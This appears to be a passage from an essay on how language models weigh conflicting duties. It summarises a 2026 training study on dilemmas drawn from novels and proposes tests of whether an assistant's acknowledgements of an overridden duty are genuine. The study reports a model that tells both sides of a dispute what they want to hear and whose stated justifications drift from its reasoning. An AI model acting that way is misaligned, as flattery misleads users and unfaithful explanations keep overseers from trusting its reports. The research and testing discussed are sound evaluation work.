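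However, following a ranking is not the kind of deliberation Millière has in mind. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells models that they should generally refuse to argue about how higher-ranking instructions apply, even if a user claims that thousands of people will die otherwise. This is a sensible defence against manipulation, but it limits the model's deliberation rather than improving it.

### Training a model on conflicts between duties

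De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model directly on such conflicts. They used a language model to find dilemmas in four nineteenth-century novels and to write each one as a situation and two duties in logical form. A solver then checked whether a character could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 candidate dilemmas passed.

The trained model was a small version of Google's Gemma 4. For each dilemma, it wrote eight answers from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. It then compared its answers in pairs and judged which was better argued. Training rewarded the winning answers for the quality of their arguments, without specifying which duty should prevail.

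| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, from either side of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct, but its judgement didn't improve. It still told both sides of a dispute what they wanted to hear in 44% of cases, and it did slightly worse on fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the easiest premise, the one in the prompt. When they showed the untrained model four chosen examples of good answers, its verdicts changed in only 2.1% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0%.

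The model also used fewer words such as "though" and "even if", which writers often use to concede a point, and more words such as "must" and "should", partly because its answers grew longer. It recognised ambiguous dilemmas as ambiguous slightly more often, in 19.1% of cases compared with 16.0%. It therefore seems to have conceded less without noticing fewer conflicts, although the two results come from different sets of dilemmas.

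The training dilemmas differ from Ross's example because the solver treats both duties as absolute, so it can't represent one outweighing the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of breaking a promise to prevent serious harm. They suggest adding weights, similar to the penalties in answer set programming. They trained only one size of model, and ran each version of the training once.

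### Why an acknowledgement is weak evidence

An assistant that writes "I know this isn't what you hoped for" may simply have learned to write that way. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the training with invented dilemmas instead of ones from novels, the model picked up most of the same style. The style seems to have come mainly from the judge, which rewarded words like "must" more than any other feature. Rewarding expressions of regret would probably have produced more of them.

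The visible answer may also differ from the reasoning that came before it. When training rewarded only the answer, the answers came to share 35% less of their vocabulary with the model's reasoning. This doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that the justification may diverge from the verdict. A concession in the answer may therefore have played no part in the decision.

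The acknowledgement would be better evidence if it changed with the size of the conflict. A tester could check this by repeatedly asking for a neighbour's private phone number, which the assistant should not give out, and changing only the reason for the request.

| Reason for asking | What the refusal overrides | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Almost nothing | A short refusal |
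| The user has the neighbour's parcel | A small benefit | A refusal and a suggestion, such as leaving a note |
| Water is coming through the ceiling from the neighbour's flat | Preventing serious damage | A refusal, what to do at once and whom to call, such as the building manager |

The tester should also vary the user's tone independently. People with a flooded kitchen are usually more upset than people who are only curious, so an assistant could appear to respond to the stakes when it was only responding to the tone. The Deep Value Benchmark separates values from trivial features in the same way. If an angry user who is only curious gets more sympathy and help than a calm user with a flooded kitchen, the assistant has learned to respond to tone instead of stakes.

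The assistant should also omit the acknowledgement when it has not overridden a duty. If the neighbour advertises the number for her plumbing business, the assistant can simply provide it, and expressing regret about her privacy would be formulaic.

The assistant's later actions are stronger evidence than anything it writes at the time. Suppose it promises a user a report by noon but has to spend the morning fixing a security fault in the company's website. When the user comes back with an unrelated question, the assistant should say that the report is late and when it will be ready. If the user had cancelled the report that morning, the assistant should not mention it. The tester can compare the two cases with the paired-run test. A developer could also train an assistant to follow up this way, but the user would then at least get the report.

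A conversation with a language model can serve as the model's override record, since it contains what the user asked for and what the model did instead. But OpenAI notes that ChatGPT conversations can grow too long for the model to process. The software then keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and it could drop an earlier promise without the user knowing.

The 2025 Model Spec proposes a separate record for agents, which lists the tools they may use, their time limit and their spending limit. A developer could add the tasks the agent has set aside and who is waiting for each one, so that the assistant would still have a record of the report when the conversation no longer contained it.
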